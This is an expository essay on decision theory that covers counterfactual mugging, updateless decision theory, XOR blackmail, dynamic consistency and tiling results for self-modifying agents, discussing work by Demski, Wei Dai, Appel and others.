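So far, the agent has observed its situation, updated its world model and then compared actions. It could instead compare policies, using the beliefs it had before it observed anything. The best policy sometimes includes an action that looks bad when the agent has to take it.

Nesov gave the standard example in 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a being that predicts perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks the agent for $100. After heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent first hears of this when the coin has already landed tails. Its expectations are then:

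c(pay) = e(pay) = −$100

c(refuse) = e(refuse) = $0

The two expectations agree, and both EDT and CDT refuse to pay. But before the toss, the policies were worth:

policy of paying: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

policy of refusing: $0

An agent is *updateless* if it does what its earlier beliefs would have recommended for the situation it is now in. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, and Demski and colleagues define two versions of it. Both use the agent's prior beliefs, without conditioning on the observation o that the agent has made:

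- UDT 1.0 picks the action a with the highest E(U | the agent's policy is to do a on observing o).
- UDT 1.1 picks the whole policy π with the highest E(U | the agent's policy is π), and then follows it.

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 both pay Omega, but they can differ when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again, knowing that this is its second try. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and one of each pays nothing. UDT 1.1 picks green both times. UDT 1.0 considers one choice at a time, so if it gives more than a 2/3 probability to picking red on the other try, it picks red on this one.

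The agreement requirement doesn't settle whether an agent should update. The requirement could also apply to policies, so that a policy's counterfactual expectation must equal its conditional expectation. An agent that expects $4,950 from the policy of paying can meet that version, while an agent that refuses to pay after tails meets the original.

### Is it reasonable to pay Omega?

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* defends paying by imagining that the coin landed heads and Omega announced that it would have given the agent $10,000 if the agent had been willing to pay. The agent would then wish it were the kind that pays. But this only shows what the agent should have wanted before the toss, because an agent that has seen tails knows it will never hear that announcement.

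The case for paying is stronger in a symmetric version of the game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 for certain, and one that always refuses gains nothing. Paying therefore makes the agent richer in the actual world. In Nesov's original version, an agent that pays after tails gets nothing back, so someone could consistently pay in the symmetric game and refuse in the original.

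The value of paying also depends on the prior. Another commenter imagines No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse Omega and nothing to the rest. Suppose the agent initially assigns probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. The policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Some commenters reply that No-mega is irrelevant once Omega has appeared. An updateless agent can't use that reply, because doing so would mean updating on Omega's appearance. It can only argue that No-mega was unlikely from the start.

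How much evidence should an updateless agent ignore? Demski and colleagues consider a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses first. At Nesov's stakes, the answer depends on how Omega makes its prediction:

- Omega may ask what the agent would do after these particular practice tosses. The agent should then use them to estimate the chance of tails, and pay if that chance is below 100/101.
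- Omega may instead give the $10,000 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over all the practice results it might have seen. The agent should then pay whatever it saw.

So UDT uses the practice tosses exactly when Omega uses them in its prediction. This is sensible, but it assumes a reasonable prior. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so an agent that reasons this way has little reason to keep commitments its earliest beliefs would have favoured. Demski and colleagues suggest conditions that might solve this, but haven't proved that they do.

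### XOR blackmail

In counterfactual mugging, the agent's answer affects what it receives in a world that didn't occur. In XOR blackmail, it affects whether anyone asks the question. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of these is true:

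- She has no termites, and she would pay on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she would refuse on receiving the letter.

Paying does nothing to the termites. Suppose, for illustration, that she has a 1% chance of having them.

| | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| When the letter comes | Only if she has no termites (99%) | Only if she has termites (1%) |
| Her loss if it comes | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
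| Her loss if it doesn't | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Average loss, calculated in advance | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Refusing is therefore the better policy by $990. But once she has the letter, e(pay) is −$1,000 and e(refuse) is −$1,000,000, so EDT pays. Under causal reasoning, with q for her probability of having termites after reading the letter:

c(refuse) = −q × $1,000,000

c(pay) = −q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

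A CDT agent refuses. If she is certain she will refuse, the letter proves she has termites, so q is 1 and c(refuse) equals e(refuse). The agreement requirement then doesn't limit c(pay), so a payer and a refuser can both satisfy it and forecast their own losses correctly.

Only the payer expects no disaster after acting, although Demski's 2018 essay claims that both agents do. A refuser who receives the letter has termites, and if she understands the letter, she expects to lose $1,000,000. This error doesn't undermine the essay's use of the problem, which requires only that both forecasts be correct.

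If she gives both responses a positive probability, agreement makes her counterfactual expectation for each equal to the conditional one, so she pays. The requirement therefore commits her to the worse policy. Among 100 homeowners with the policy of paying, one has termites and the other 99 receive the letter and pay. Among 100 who would refuse, one also has termites, but none pay. A defender of EDT can point out that among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $999,000 less than those who refuse, but this is because only the refusers' houses had termites to begin with. *Functional Decision Theory* adds that the tickle defence doesn't help, because an EDT agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly.

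Demski doesn't consider this a real counterexample to the claim that CDT equals EDT. To decide whether to send the letter, the predictor has to work out how the recipient would respond, even if it never sends the letter. If it does this by running a copy of her, the copy reads a letter that doesn't exist. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the copy faces the same situation as the real participant. Demski concludes that the recipient should either reason updatelessly or doubt that the letter in her hand is real.

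### When the best action belongs to the best policy

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it never wants its later choices to differ from the ones it will make. Demski argues that EDT has this property whenever payoffs depend only on the actions the agent takes, not on what it would have done in other situations.

He pictures every possible history of observations and actions as a branching tree. Under his condition, a choice at one point in the tree affects only the branches that follow from it. It doesn't change the chance of reaching that point or the payoffs on other branches. The choice therefore adds this much to the value of the agent's policy:

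P(reaching the point) × e(a at that point)

Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of reaching a point where e(a) = 10 and e(b) = 4. Planning to take action a there adds 3 to the value of its policy, and planning to take action b adds 1.2. Both values are multiplied by the same 0.3, so the agent ranks the two actions the same way in advance as it does on arrival.

The condition rules out any problem where the agent's answer at one point affects something outside the branches that follow from it:

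| Problem | What the agent's answer affects elsewhere | Does the condition exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Nothing, since it learns nothing about the opaque box before choosing | No |
| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Whether it sees a full box | Yes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Whether it reaches town | Yes |
| XOR blackmail | Whether it receives the letter | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | What it gets after heads | Yes |

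(In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a traveller from the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town, where paying no longer benefits her.)

The original Newcomb problem is the important case because EDT makes the choice there that it would have committed to, while CDT doesn't. Demski acknowledges that CDT can pass a different test of consistency. If a causal reasoner is asked beforehand whether to intervene on its later choice and make it take one box, with the forecast left unchanged, it declines, so it agrees with the choice it will later make. He finds this test less useful, since the same agent would accept a commitment that the Predictor could foresee. That is a good reason to prefer his test, but it depends on treating the forecast as varying with the choice, which a defender of CDT denies once the forecast has been made.

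### Would the agent rewrite itself?

An agent that can edit its own code can act on such disagreements by changing how it chooses. Researchers say a property of an agent *tiles* if the agent has no motive to change it. A decision theory that recommends switching to another fails by its own standard. Demski has looked to tiling for further support for the agreement requirement.

One result is Eisenstat's theorem about envying another agent's actions, which Demski mentioned in connection with the unfair game of matching pennies. It concerns an agent that uses logical induction and can calculate the utility of any sequence of actions. Eventually, the agent doesn't expect to gain by letting another program choose its next few actions, provided that program's choices are easy to compute.

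The key assumption is that the agent's overall expected utility comes to equal its expectation for the specific action it selects. If it gives its best action an expected utility of 0.7, it must expect 0.7 overall. This must hold even if a fixed number of its past actions had been different. Write a* for the action it selects and b for the action another program would select. For a single step, the proof is then short:

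E(U) = c(a*) ≥ c(b)

The equality is the assumption, and the inequality holds because the agent always picks the action with the highest counterfactual expectation. The equality fails in unfair matching pennies, where the agent expects 0 overall but 1/2 from either move.

Agreement guarantees the equality. The agent's overall expectation is the average of its conditional expectations, weighted by the probability of each action. Under agreement, it is also the weighted average of its counterfactual expectations. If one action looks clearly best, the agent can predict that it will take that action, so the average is close to the action's value. If several actions tie for best, the average is their common value.

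But Demski concedes in his 2018 essay that the equality can also hold without agreement, either because the agent knows exactly what it will do, whatever it believes about the other actions, or because its errors cancel. Suppose it is equally likely to take either of two actions, with conditional expectations of 4 and 8 and a counterfactual expectation of 6 for each. It expects 6 overall, as the theorem requires, although both counterfactual expectations are wrong by 2. Demski finds this second possibility odd but has no strong argument against it. His reason not to rely on the first is that some situations make an agent's action unpredictable to it. For example, someone might offer the agent $100 minus a dollar for each percentage point of probability it had given to the action it takes.

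Even where Eisenstat's theorem applies, it doesn't show that the agent won't rewrite its own code. Counterfactual mugging satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, yet an agent that knew the game was coming would rewrite itself to pay. The theorem compares only sequences of actions that agents carry out. The agent may have no reason to envy what another agent does when the coin lands tails, but it can still envy the $10,000 that the other agent gets on heads for being willing to pay on tails.

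Alex Appel's *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* addresses self-modification directly. At each step, the agent chooses both an action and the program that will choose next. Appel tries to prove that an agent that maximises expected utility will keep choosing successors that do the same, if ties go in their favour. The proof uses four assumptions:

- *Equal expectations.* The agent expects the same from "whatever I choose" as from the specific action and successor it chooses.
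- *Fairness.* An action and successor are worth the same whichever program selects them.
- *Strategy stealing.* The agent can work out what a rival program would do and copy it.
- *Trust in later beliefs.* The agent's present expectations, given an action, match what it expects its later self to believe.

The idea is that a rival program could be a better successor only because it would make better moves. The maximiser therefore gains nothing by becoming the rival if it can copy those moves (strategy stealing), but it might gain if it can't. Suppose the environment rewards a dance, and the agent only half remembers the steps but has a program that contains them all. The agent then has a reason to hand control to that program.

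Appel notes that matching pennies again breaks the equal-expectations assumption for CDT, but not for EDT. The proof also fails if the agent explores, because an exploring agent doesn't always take the action that looks best. Yet without exploration, the conditional expectations the proof relies on may be meaningless. Appel is unsure what such an agent would do in Parfit's hitchhiker. The proof also needs exact equalities, which a logical inductor reaches only in the limit. A commenter objected to the assumption about later beliefs, and Appel became less confident that it holds for every condition. The result is therefore weak evidence for agreement, though it is suggestive that both proofs need nearly the same equality.

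Updateless agents have simpler tiling theorems. Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification, as long as a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. For any such policy, another policy behaves identically without self-modification, so the two are worth the same. They find this unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 settles everything in one enormous calculation and never has to trust a later decision. UDT 1.0 does have to trust its later decisions, but its theorems need a further assumption that rules out coordination failures like the one in the button example. The most realistic theorem also requires the agent to estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice.

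### One theory out of three

These results made it less clear why Demski should defend the equality of CDT and EDT in particular. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, written before his tree argument, he points out that the Dutch book he uses against CDT exploits a dynamic inconsistency, although EDT is dynamically inconsistent too. If dynamic inconsistency is the fault, the argument seems to favour UDT over both.

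The essay tries to bring all three theories together by letting the agent doubt where it is. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of the agent and telling the copy that the coin landed tails. An agent that hears "tails" may then be the real one after tails or the copy after heads. If it gives these equal probability and cares about the money the real agent gets:

c(pay) = e(pay) = 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

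The agent has updated on everything it knows and still pays. Its calculation is the same as before the toss because hearing "tails" no longer rules out heads.

When a world contains several copies of the agent, the agent also needs a rule for how likely it is to be each copy. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), the agent weights each world's probability by the number of copies in it. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), the agent keeps each world's original probability and divides it equally among the copies in that world. Jessica Taylor showed that CDT can behave like UDT if it uses SIA, and Caspar Oesterheld found a similar result for EDT with SSA. Demski proposed that both combinations amount to UDT 1.0.

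Wei Dai showed in the comments that a policy can be stable under CDT with SIA without being the best one. In his example, a driver passes two exits that look the same and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so he should never leave. But suppose he uses CDT with SIA and expects always to take the exit. He then concludes that he must be at the first one. If he drove on, he would leave at the second and get 0, so he prefers to leave now and get 1. Always leaving is therefore stable, though it is worth half as much as never leaving.

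EDT with SSA avoids the mistake because it treats the choice at one exit as the choice at both. It still can't coordinate copies that observe different things, but UDT 1.0 probably can in some cases. Dai therefore ranked UDT 1.0 above EDT with SSA, and EDT with SSA above CDT with SIA. Demski agreed and corrected the essay.

The essay also suggests how an agent might learn about policies it doesn't follow. Suppose it repeatedly faces two transparent boxes, a small one with $100 and a large one that a perfect predictor fills with $1,000 only if the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large one full. The agent never sees a full large box in a round where it would take both, so its experience can't correct a false belief about what would happen if it did. But it can run its own code on the input "the large box is full" to check what it would have done. If its behaviour varies between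 rounds, it will find that it gets $1,000 in rounds where its policy is to leave the small box and $100 in rounds where its policy is to take both.

Demski hadn't managed to turn this idea into a working learning method. He later added a note to the essay saying he no longer endorses its direction, though he stands by most of its specific observations and would be excited if someone found a version that works.
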